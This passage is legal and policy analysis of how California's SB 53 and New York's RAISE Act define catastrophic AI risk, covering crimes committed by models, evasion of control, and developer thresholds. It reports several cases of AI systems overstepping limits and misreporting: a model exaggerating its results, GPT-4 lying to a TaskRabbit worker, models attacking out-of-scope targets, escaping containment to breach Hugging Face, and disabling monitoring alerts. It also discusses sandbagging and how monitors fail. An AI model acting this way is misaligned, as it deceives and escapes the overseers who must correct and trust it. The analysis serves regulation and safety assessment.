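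The same wording can therefore cover different conduct, at least if each state's courts apply their own criminal law. New York's courts might not. DWT describes the March 2026 amendment as aligning the RAISE Act with California's law, which is a reason to give the four words the same meaning in both states. The use of "theft" rather than New York's own term, "larceny", is another. Until a court decides, it is safer for a developer covered by both laws to include conduct that would be a crime under either state's definition.

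### Intent when the actor is a model

All four crimes normally depend on the offender's state of mind. New York Courts' *Assault in the Second Degree*, a model instruction for juries, defines intent as a "conscious objective or purpose". Theft by fraud in California requires someone to act "knowingly and designedly". A judge would want to avoid the philosophical question of whether a model can have a conscious purpose.

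If the model itself had to have criminal intent, a developer could argue that software never does, and half the prong would have no effect. Courts try to avoid reading statutes that way. The drafters also seem to have seen the problem, since they asked whether the conduct would be a named crime if a human had committed it.

There are still two ways to imagine a human doing what the model did. One is to consider only the outward act, so a model that sends $1.5 billion to the wrong account has taken someone else's money. The other is to consider the circumstances too, including what information the model had, what goal it was pursuing and whether it hid what it did. On this second reading, a human who mistyped an account number wouldn't be a thief, but one who forged an approval to move the money would be.

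The second approach is better, because conduct alone often doesn't make a crime. Juries already have to infer a human defendant's intent from planning, lies and attempts to cover up. A model's logs may contain the same kinds of evidence, and sometimes a written plan, though a model's stated reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted.

Fraud is the hardest of these cases. If a model invents an investment return and collects $1 billion from a pension fund, it matters whether the model had information showing that the figure was false, because a human who honestly believed a false figure wouldn't be committing fraud. Models often produce false statements without any sign of a plan to deceive. For example, Claude exaggerated its results to GTG-1002's operators.

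This approach is awkward when someone has lied to the model. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. A human contractor who believed the same story might lack the intent to steal, so the conduct might not be theft. The text doesn't apply this human comparison to cyberattacks, so an unauthorised break-in can be a cyberattack whatever the attacker believed.

### Serious crimes that the prong leaves out

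The list of crimes is short and leaves out arson, kidnapping and the deliberate destruction of property. If a model used robots to burn down an empty chip factory worth $3 billion, this prong wouldn't cover it, although the evading control prong might if the model was also disobeying its user. The original RAISE Act's broader wording would have covered much of what the list omits.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. A fire that kills people can amount to murder in both states, even if the arsonist didn't intend to kill anyone. Robbery includes theft. And if the model had destroyed the factory by hacking its control systems, the act would be a cyberattack.

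Manslaughter is a more worrying omission, because a model that kills people may well do so through recklessness. In New York, a reckless killing might still be covered as assault, since the victims suffered injuries before they died. In California, the same deaths could fall outside the prong because the state's assault law doesn't cover recklessness.

The named crimes include murder and assault, and a model can hurt people through machines it controls, systems it breaks into or people it hires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. A courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb for a model takes part in the attack but isn't overseeing or supervising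 the model, so its conduct would probably still fall within the prong.

### Matching the prong to developers' cyber thresholds

Developers' cyber thresholds usually include help given to human attackers, so they don't match the prong exactly. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can meet this threshold even if a human directs the whole operation.

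The Critical level is closer to the statute. A model can reach it either by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The second route comes close to describing a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

A developer still shouldn't wait for Critical before considering the prong. A model at High may already be able to run an attack on its own, and the statute doesn't require the target to be well defended or the method to be new. An automated attack that spreads through thousands of badly protected hospital computers could harm more than 50 people using flaws that have been public for years.

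Setting a threshold that also covers human-directed attacks does no legal harm. It's probably sensible, since the same skills serve both kinds of attack and a developer can't know in advance how closely a criminal will watch the model. It becomes a problem if the developer uses the narrower statutory test to dismiss evidence that would have met its own threshold.

### What current models can do

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. These safeguards may reduce the risk, but they don't change what the underlying model can do. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a large autonomous cyberattack is unforeseeable after rating the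 model Critical under its own framework.

A designation is a company's judgement, though, and doesn't show how often a model succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured success rates on a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

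The increase from 3 to 6 completed runs could be chance, since each version had only ten runs. Two equally capable versions, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by at least this much in about a quarter of comparisons. For this prong, it matters more that a model can finish at all, because each completed run is an attack that didn't need a human to intervene partway through.

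Long attacks succeed only if each step is very reliable. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, finishing 3 runs in 10 would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98%. So a small improvement in reliability can double the number of completed attacks. An attacker can also try more than once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, although on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders. A simulation also can't show whether the attack would do $1 billion of damage.

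Another AISI result bears more directly on human oversight because nobody requested the attacks, whereas the model in the range test was told to attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches organisations by compromising software they rely on. All runs were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

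In those runs, no human had chosen the target or approved the break-in, so a developer couldn't use the best arguments against covering GTG-1002. Because the runs were simulated and lacked classifiers, 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the released product would do this. It is still good evidence about the model before safeguards. There is also a real precedent: OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

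Long-running agency, the ability to pursue a goal over days without help, matters for every crime in the prong. Anthropic reports that Claude kept track of GTG-1002's operations across sessions spanning several days, though the operators' software did part of that work. Most of the operators' tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. Tests of whether a model can carry out attacks unattended therefore need to give it similar software and tools.

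### Few thresholds for crimes other than hacking

There is much less to report on theft, extortion, assault and murder. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with no separate category for fraud or violence. It no longer tracks persuasion, which was in the 2023 version and is probably the ability most relevant to fraud.

Two other companies came closer to covering the statutory crimes in their 2025 frameworks. Meta listed widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud and scams among its cyber risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Neither risk matches the crimes exactly, because Meta's could arise with humans running the scams, and manipulation isn't necessarily fraud or extortion.

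A cyber threshold will cover some of these crimes, since the most plausible way for a model to steal $1 billion at once is to break into a bank's computer systems. It won't cover a model that impersonates the bank's chief executive for three weeks and persuades the treasurer to send the money. An assessor of that kind of fraud would want to know whether the model can keep up a false identity, adapt when the victim becomes suspicious, and get through payment checks. Extortion would require some of the same skills, plus the ability to find damaging information and make a credible threat.

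Developers could test for this much as AISI tests hacking. They could build a simulated company with payment controls and staff who ask questions, give the model a goal that is easier to reach by cheating, and count how often it commits fraud without being caught. For violent crimes, it may make more sense to look at what the model is connected to, because a model that controls ten thousand vehicles poses very different risks from the same model in a chat window.

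## A model evading the control of its developer or user

The third prong covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Unlike the other two prongs, it names no weapon, crime or type of attack. Neither act defines "evading", "control" or "user".

### What counts as evading control

"Control" could mean the practical ability to direct, change and stop a model. OpenAI takes roughly this view in its Frontier Governance Framework, which describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

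The text makes it less likely that "control" refers to an individual safeguard, such as a content filter. The prong uses the singular "control", while the definition of a critical safety incident refers to a model subverting "the controls or monitoring" of its developer. A model that gets past one filter has defeated a control, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI's framework blurs this difference by paraphrasing the prong as evading "the controls" of a developer or user.

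In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident, which would have made the meaning of "control" more specific. The enacted law doesn't expressly require this disclosure, so a developer's framework might comply without addressing shutdown.

"Evading" suggests that the model's own behaviour defeats the control. Suppose a model runs the pumps at a chemical works. On this reading, it evades control if it receives the operator's stop command and keeps pumping, but not if the operator loses control because a storm cuts the connection.

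An ordinary software fault probably isn't enough for this prong, though a court could disagree. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The July version of SB 53 required developers to test for malfunctions, misuse and models evading control, as though the three were separate. But the committee's September analysis classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction.

A model that openly refuses to shut down can fall under this prong, because the words "deceptive techniques" appear only in the incident definition. The model doesn't have to be conscious either, although The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* jokes that lawmakers fear a "semi-sentient" one. The same article suggests that OpenAI's defence in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide amounts to saying that ChatGPT evaded its developer's control. That uses the phrase loosely, because a chatbot that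 gives terrible answers in an ordinary conversation may fail its user badly, but its developer can still change or withdraw it.

### Escaping the developer, the user or both

The natural reading of "or" is that evading the control of either the developer or the user is enough. If a model had to evade both, a developer could answer every concern by pointing to its own remote off switch, even if nobody at the company noticed the problem in time to use it.

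Summaries of this prong sometimes leave out the user. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) refers to "evading developer control", and a Lawfare article describes the prong in much the same way. An assessor who relied on either would miss the second case below.

| Illustration | Does the model evade its developer? | Does it evade its user? |
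|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to an outside server and ignores everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A model ignores a hospital's instructions, but its developer can still shut it down | No | Yes |
| A criminal tells a model to attack a water company, and it obeys | Probably not | No |
| The criminal also tells it to disable the developer's monitoring, and it obeys | Arguably | No |
| A developer publishes a model's weights and can't recall the copies | No | No |
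| A model refuses a user's order because its developer trained it to | No | Probably not |

The model that attacks the water company does what its user wants. The developer would have forbidden the attack, but the developer's disapproval alone shouldn't make the attack evasion. If it did, nearly all misuse would fall under this prong, and the limits in the other two ("expert-level" assistance, no meaningful human oversight) would hardly matter.

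The case is harder when the criminal tells the model to disable the monitoring. The model is still obeying its user, but it is also working against its developer, and the text doesn't say that a model must act on its own initiative for the provision to apply. I expect a developer to argue that the criminal evaded its control and used the model as a tool. The better answer probably depends on how much the model did to escape the developer's control.

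Refusals create the opposite problem. A dam operator might order a model to open a gate, and the model might wrongly take the order for sabotage and refuse, causing a flood that kills 80 people. The operator couldn't control the model, but the developer had deliberately limited what users could make it do. "Evading" seems the wrong word for a refusal that the developer built in, although a court would be reluctant to say so after 80 deaths.

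### Any kind of harm, but only with a path to catastrophe

Because this prong isn't limited to specific crimes, it can cover disasters that the autonomous conduct prong misses. For example, it covers the burning of the empty $3 billion chip factory if the model directing the robots ignored an order to stop. An assessor also doesn't need to decide what a human's state of mind would have been.

The prong also has no condition about human oversight. Suppose a model managing a power grid ignores commands from the engineers supervising it for ten minutes, and the resulting blackout kills 70 people. The engineers' supervision might exclude the event from the autonomous conduct prong, but it would not exclude it from this one.

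Evasion alone isn't a catastrophic risk. A model that escapes its test environment and spends a month solving chess problems on a rented server has evaded control without killing anyone or destroying anything. The developer still has to consider what else the model could have done there. An escape by a model that can only play chess might matter far less than the same escape by one that can attack hospitals.

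Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* both list evading control alongside the casualty and property damage thresholds, as if it were enough by itself to make a risk catastrophic. On that reading, the chess-playing model would pose a catastrophic risk.

The harm must also arise from the incident in which the model evades control. If a model disables its monitoring and an unrelated wiring fault later burns down the data centre, the fire doesn't count. The single-incident rule also fits gradual loss of control badly. A model that quietly steered a company's decisions for two years could cause enormous damage without any one event that a court would call an incident.

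### Three phrases about control

The two acts use three similar phrases in different places. AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains all three, and the New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same wording for the duty on internal use.

| Phrase | Where it appears | Harm needed | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evading the control" | Definition of catastrophic risk | A risk of harm above the size threshold | Mainly large frontier developers |
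| "Loss of control" | List of critical safety incidents | Actual death or bodily injury, even to one person | All frontier developers |
| "Circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Framework duty on internal use | A catastrophic risk, but no actual harm | Large frontier developers |

"Evading" is something the model does, but the people in charge can suffer a "loss of control" without it, as they could in the storm at the chemical works. If the pumps killed one worker, the developer might have to report an incident even though the event would be far too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

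Oversight also differs from control, because it means watching a model rather than being able to direct it. A model that hides its work from a monitor but stops when told has circumvented oversight, and its developer could argue that it hasn't evaded control. I think that argument is weak, because someone who can't see what a model is doing won't know when to stop it.

The structure of the framework duty supports this too. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A risk can be catastrophic only through one of the three prongs. So the drafters must have thought that circumventing oversight could lead to one of them, and evading control is the most obvious candidate. (The autonomous conduct prong is another, since a model that dodges its overseers may leave itself with no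 meaningful oversight.)

The phrase probably came from the governor's working group. The September analysis quotes the group's warning that capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety". The group was particularly concerned about models that companies were still testing or using internally, which explains why the phrase appears in that duty.

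California's findings give "loss of control" as an example of catastrophic risk, and the only prong that resembles it is evading control. The two phrases may therefore overlap, although courts usually assume that different words in a statute have different meanings. An assessor should use the exact phrase each duty uses, without assuming that the phrases have clearly separate meanings.

### From evasion to what developers test

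No single test shows whether a model could evade control. Developers look at several abilities and tendencies that could contribute to it:

- **Self-replication** is the ability to copy the model's weights and software to another machine and keep running there. It would make a model much harder to shut down.
- **Deceiving the developer** covers false reports about the model's work and deliberately poor performance on tests, known as sandbagging.
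- **Awareness of being tested** isn't evasion, but it weakens the other evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.
- **Acting outside authorised scope** means doing things that nobody permitted, such as changing a second database when asked to repair the first. Sometimes the model has simply misunderstood the request.

AISI has measured self-replication by testing models on parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But to replicate, a model has to complete every step, as in a long cyberattack. If replication took four steps and a model always succeeded at three and always failed at the fourth, its average success rate would be 75%, but it would never replicate.

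These tests also tell the model to make the attempt, so they can't show whether it would try unprompted.

### Why ability and inclination need different evidence

Suppose one model tries to escape in one session in a million and succeeds in half its attempts, while another tries in one session in a thousand and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. The second model is worse at escaping but will escape 20 times as often, on average once in 100,000 sessions compared with once in 2 million.

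Both statutes refer to a model's ability to evade control and to the likelihood that it will. The duty to set thresholds concerns ability, since it covers "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk concerns a foreseeable risk of harm from a model "doing" something, so the likelihood that the model will do it also matters. A developer that has tested only ability has therefore done what the threshold duty literally requires but may still have little idea how large the risk is.

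A model's ability to evade control is easier to test than its inclination to do so, because evaluators can instruct it to try. If it fails even though they tried hard to help it succeed, the result is reassuring, unless the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Inclination is harder to test because the worrying behaviour may be rare. If evaluators run 10,000 realistic tests and see no attempt to evade control, the usual statistical bound allows a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. For a product with 100 million sessions a day, that could mean 30,000 attempts daily. Most would presumably be trivial, but the developer can't learn that from the tests. The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being tested.

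### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

OpenAI's current tiers for loss of control combine general ability with the ability to avoid detection.

| Tier | General ability | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts | Deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained work | Can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation |
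| 3 | Beats leading experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The tiers also cover conduct that would be one of the four named crimes, because OpenAI's framework puts such conduct under loss of control.

All three tiers describe what a model can do, regardless of how often it tries. Tying the tiers to general ability is also a weakness, because a model might evade a small hospital's basic controls without matching an expert at anything. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must meet both halves of a description to reach a tier. Tier 3 is also hard to confirm, because it describes evasion that monitoring can't reliably detect. A developer that waits for proof might never get it, so it has to act once it can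 no longer rule the tier out.

The tiers go further than OpenAI's earlier work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards among its research categories because they didn't yet meet all five criteria for full tracking, one of which was that a risk be measurable.

In a later dispute, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped required misalignment safeguards (protections against a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend) when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber risk. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on an ability that has no agreed test. The models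 that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly ran independently for days, so the same defence would be much harder to make for them.

That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. A similar dispute about the Frontier Governance Framework could have legal consequences, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish under these laws.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach the same problem

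Anthropic relies more on an overall judgement. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it considered the model's abilities, the model's observed behaviour and the company's safeguards, and concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. It has since rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

This approach usefully takes inclination into account. But "very low" isn't a probability and is hard to compare with the statutory word "material". The rating also counts safeguards as reducing the risk, while the framework provisions seem to call for assessing the risk without them first. Someone checking such a rating against the statutes should ask what it would have been if the monitoring had failed.

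Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's tiers. Its levels concern whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company also described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

None of the three companies had a settled threshold in these documents for a model's inclination to evade control. That's understandable, since a company can't easily publish a rule such as "no more than one attempt per million sessions" if it has no reliable way to count attempts. But without a threshold, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement for the part of the risk that is hardest to check.

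### GPT-6.1 Astra and the evidence from behaviour

OpenAI's recent decisions rely more on model behaviour than its tiers do. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

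This is good evidence that a leading developer considers inclination serious enough to delay a product. It doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra posed a catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. Going outside a task's limits can be as minor as editing the wrong file, and OpenAI has not explained how the behavior in its tests could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Neither act required the delay.

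OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. It also evaluates "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

That change came after models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. The Next Web reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing use, and OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs.

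Monitorability is useful for this prong because it concerns the developer's ability to oversee the model. A developer may be unable to establish what a model is inclined to do, but it can plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches. Still, a monitor that catches 99 of 100 planted examples might miss a kind of bad behaviour that the developer did not think to include.

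### Can a law rest on a risk this hard to measure?

Critics told California's legislators that the evidence on AI safety was still too limited to justify regulation, and they had a point about this prong in particular. According to the September analysis, there is "considerable disagreement among experts" about rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the body of evidence is small. Much of the evidence it cites comes from artificial settings, such as a chess game in which a model tried to cheat by hacking its opponent. OpenAI's 2025 criteria kept most of these abilities out of its fully tracked categories.

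When a risk is vaguely defined, the duty to address it can also have little effect. If nobody agrees how to measure evasion, a company can set an exploratory threshold and report that its model falls below it, while telling the public little that anyone could disprove. A more cautious company might look more dangerous only because it tested more thoroughly and published alarming results.

The other side argues that waiting is risky. The committee's July analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that delay could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible. That concern is especially strong here because a model that has escaped may be difficult to bring back under control. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also point out that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

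On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, with monitorability as the first test, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The company also suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough indicator of intelligence, but cautioned that an intelligence score wouldn't guarantee that people could control the model.

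I think the risk is measurable enough for what these two acts require. Developers must describe their thresholds, report their assessments and avoid misleading statements, and a company can do all of that while admitting that its tests are weak. The risk isn't yet measurable enough for a fixed statutory limit on evasion, such as a score above which a model would be illegal. A regulator that wanted to block releases would need better evidence of whether models are inclined to evade control, or would have to rely on things it can check more directly, such as whether the monitor and off switch work.

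## Writing or checking a framework against the three prongs

A frontier AI framework has to turn the definition of catastrophic risk into tests that a developer can run before anything goes wrong. Neither act prescribes how to do this. The procedure below starts from a disaster described in the acts and works back to a test. Someone checking a finished framework can follow the same steps to see which ones the developer skipped.

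### From a prong to a threshold

1. List the model abilities that could lead to each prong.
2. For each ability, describe a path to more than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.
3. Set the threshold at a point on that path before the harm, early enough to leave time for safeguards.
4. Choose the test, and decide in advance which result means that the model has crossed the threshold.
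5. Attach mitigations to that result, and name the person who decides whether they are good enough.
6. Go through the steps again for the company's internal use of the model.

METR (2025) published an example framework, written for a hypothetical developer, that also starts by identifying and analysing risks. The framework draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a developer who copies it still has to check it against the three prongs.

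| Prong | Abilities to list | Part of the path that is easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Planning, troubleshooting and teaching the relevant technical work, for each of the four weapon types | How the weapon reaches more than 50 people |
| Autonomous conduct | Running long attacks alone, keeping up a false identity, making credible threats, controlling machines | How the losses come from one incident |
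| Evading control | Copying itself, hiding its work from monitors, carrying on after a stop command | What the model does afterwards that hurts anyone |

The second step limits the length of the list. If nobody can describe a plausible way for an ability to lead to harm on the statutory scale, the developer can leave that ability out, but should record why. That record will matter if someone later claims that the developer misled the public about its risks.

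Placing the threshold is harder. A threshold of "the model can kill more than 50 people without help" would match the statute closely, but it would be crossed too late to be useful, because the developer would already have the dangerous model on its servers. A threshold of "the model can write working code" would be too low, because every frontier model would cross it and the developer would learn nothing.

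### An illustration, from prong to finished statement

This invented example covers cyberattacks under the autonomous conduct prong. A criminal tells a model to extort money from hospitals and then leaves it alone. The model:

1. breaks into a company that supplies software to 40 hospitals
2. takes over the server that sends out the software's updates
3. plants malicious code in the next update
4. shuts down all 40 hospitals' systems at the same moment

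If the outage seriously injures two patients at each hospital, the total is 80. The injuries all come from one update, so there is a good case that they count as a single incident.

The developer puts its threshold at the second step. A model that controls the update server needs little extra skill to finish the attack, so a threshold at the third step would leave almost no safety margin.

The developer then needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the model takes over the server in 5% of attempts. A criminal who tried 20 similar suppliers would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer wants a test that would reveal a 5% success rate. At that rate, a model has less than a 5% chance of failing all of 60 independent runs. The developer therefore counts even one success in 60 runs as crossing the threshold.

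This rule will cause false alarms. A model with a true success rate of only 1% would trigger it about 45% of the time. The developer can accept this error rate, or pay for more runs and set a finer cut-off.

The finished statement might read:

> A model reaches our autonomous intrusion threshold if it takes over the update server of our simulated software supplier in at least one of 60 runs. In each run, the model gets a general goal, standard security tools and no human help, and we switch off its safety filters. We run this test before we first deploy a model, before employees first use it with internet access, and after every substantial modification. If we can't finish the test, or suspect that the model underperformed on purpose, we treat the threshold as reached. Once a model reaches the threshold, we don't deploy it or give it internet access until our monitoring has stopped at least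 95 of 100 staged attacks before they reached the update server, and an outside tester has confirmed that result. The head of safety makes the final decision and signs a written record of it.

An outsider with access to the company's records could check almost every sentence of this. A commitment such as "We regularly assess our models for advanced cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards" is harder to check, because almost any testing and safeguards would satisfy it.

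The illustration also shows why one threshold may not be enough. If monitoring stops 95% of attacks and the model would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, the criminal's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 5%. But a later model might succeed half the time, and the same monitoring would then leave the criminal with about a 40% chance. Both acts allow for "multiple-tiered thresholds", and this developer needs a second tier with stronger safeguards.

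*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts something similar for the whole industry. It proposes a procedure for converting companies' differently worded thresholds into minimum numerical standards, along with the evidence an auditor would need for each. This would make frameworks much easier to compare. However, it covers cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, so it doesn't directly supply a standard for evading control.

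### Repeating the steps for internal use

A developer can't simply reuse its deployment thresholds for internal use, because a model used internally may need fewer steps to cause harm. If the company in the illustration also makes popular software and its engineers let the model help maintain it, the model may already have legitimate access to the update server. A test of whether the model can break in would then miss the danger.

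For internal use, the threshold should depend partly on what the model can access. The company might require human approval before any model publishes an update, whatever the model's test scores. It would then test whether the model can bypass that approval.

It should also test the monitoring itself, since both acts mention models that circumvent oversight mechanisms. OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's lawsuit against the company, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

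Both acts require the framework to cover a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word, so a company might argue that a trial with 20 engineers doesn't count. The illustration ties the review to what the model can access instead of the number of users, because even a trial that small should be reviewed if the engineers have given the model access to the internet.

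### The framework items that depend on the definition

Each act lists ten subjects for the framework. Four refer directly to catastrophic risk: thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment and internal use. A fifth, the deployment review, relies on the same assessments and mitigations, so a developer that reads a prong too narrowly will probably get all five wrong.

The framework must cover both "defining and assessing" thresholds, so it must state each capability level and explain how the developer checks whether a model has reached it.

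**Mitigations** must follow from the results of those assessments. A long list of safeguards isn't enough if none of them is tied to a particular result.

The **deployment review** has to consider the assessments and whether the mitigations are adequate. A checker should look for a step at which someone could delay the release. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or independent audits.

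Neither act expressly requires a developer to hire **third-party assessors**. The developer must describe how it approaches or handles their use, and its transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could truthfully report that.

The item on internal use covers both assessing and managing the risk. A framework that describes tests before release but has no rules for employees' access leaves out much of what the item covers.

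The other items, which support the first five, cover technical standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incident response and internal governance. For example, the developer must explain in its update policy how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

The two states introduce the list differently. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each item. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE amendment, it "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each item.

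The difference could matter most for thresholds. The sentence "We compare our models' abilities with those of human specialists and increase safeguards as risks grow" describes an approach, but it leaves out the tests, the cut-off and the safeguards, so it doesn't describe in detail how the developer handles thresholds. "Handles" also suggests actual practice, so a plan the company hasn't yet put into effect may not be enough in New York.

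California's law still requires the developer to describe its approach to both defining and assessing thresholds. The act's findings also call for "standardized, and objective reporting", which someone could cite to argue that a page of general principles doesn't comply. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make while implementing the law.

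New York doesn't define "in detail" either. DIGIT may be able to explain the phrase by rule, and the act expressly allows DIGIT to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

A company that publishes one framework for both states will need to meet New York's standard from 1 January 2027. The extra detail will then matter in California too, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. A promise to run 60 tests is easier to break than a promise to test regularly, so companies have a reason to stay vague, though New York's wording discourages it.

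Both acts let developers redact the public version where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Redacting the design of the simulated supplier would be easy to justify, but hiding the existence of a threshold would be much harder to justify.

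### How the published frameworks are organised

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's framework to 19 December 2025 and reports that it was the first from a major developer. The dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| Developer | Document | Organisation against the prongs |
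|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Maps existing categories: CBRN threats, cyber offence, and AI sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, current version | Maps its own tiers and paraphrases some statutory wording; puts the four named crimes under loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Own categories, including harmful manipulation and undermining human control |
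| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Own categories, with large-scale fraud among the cyber risks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Own categories, from before SB 53 became law |

The documents from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from before Newsom signed SB 53, so a gap in one of them isn't evidence that the company is breaking the law now. The *AI Safety Index* reports that all five companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks. Anyone checking a framework should find the version in force on the day the company released the model.

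Mapping existing categories onto the prongs is sensible because developers already have tests for them, but anything without an existing category can be missed. The four named crimes are the most likely to be missed. Anthropic's summary of its framework lists no category for murder, assault, extortion or theft, although cyber offence and loss of control will cover some of the same conduct. OpenAI includes the crimes under loss of control, but a model could defraud a bank on a user's instructions without anyone losing control of it.

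A framework that only repeated the statutory wording would avoid these gaps on paper, but it would leave the developer with nothing to test. A good framework probably needs both the statutory wording, to show that it covers everything, and the developer's own categories, to connect that wording to evidence.

Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that SB 53 doesn't apply. But the act defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, not its title, so the Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy also qualifies. A misleading claim about keeping a promise might also count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document contains the promise.

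### How a framework fails

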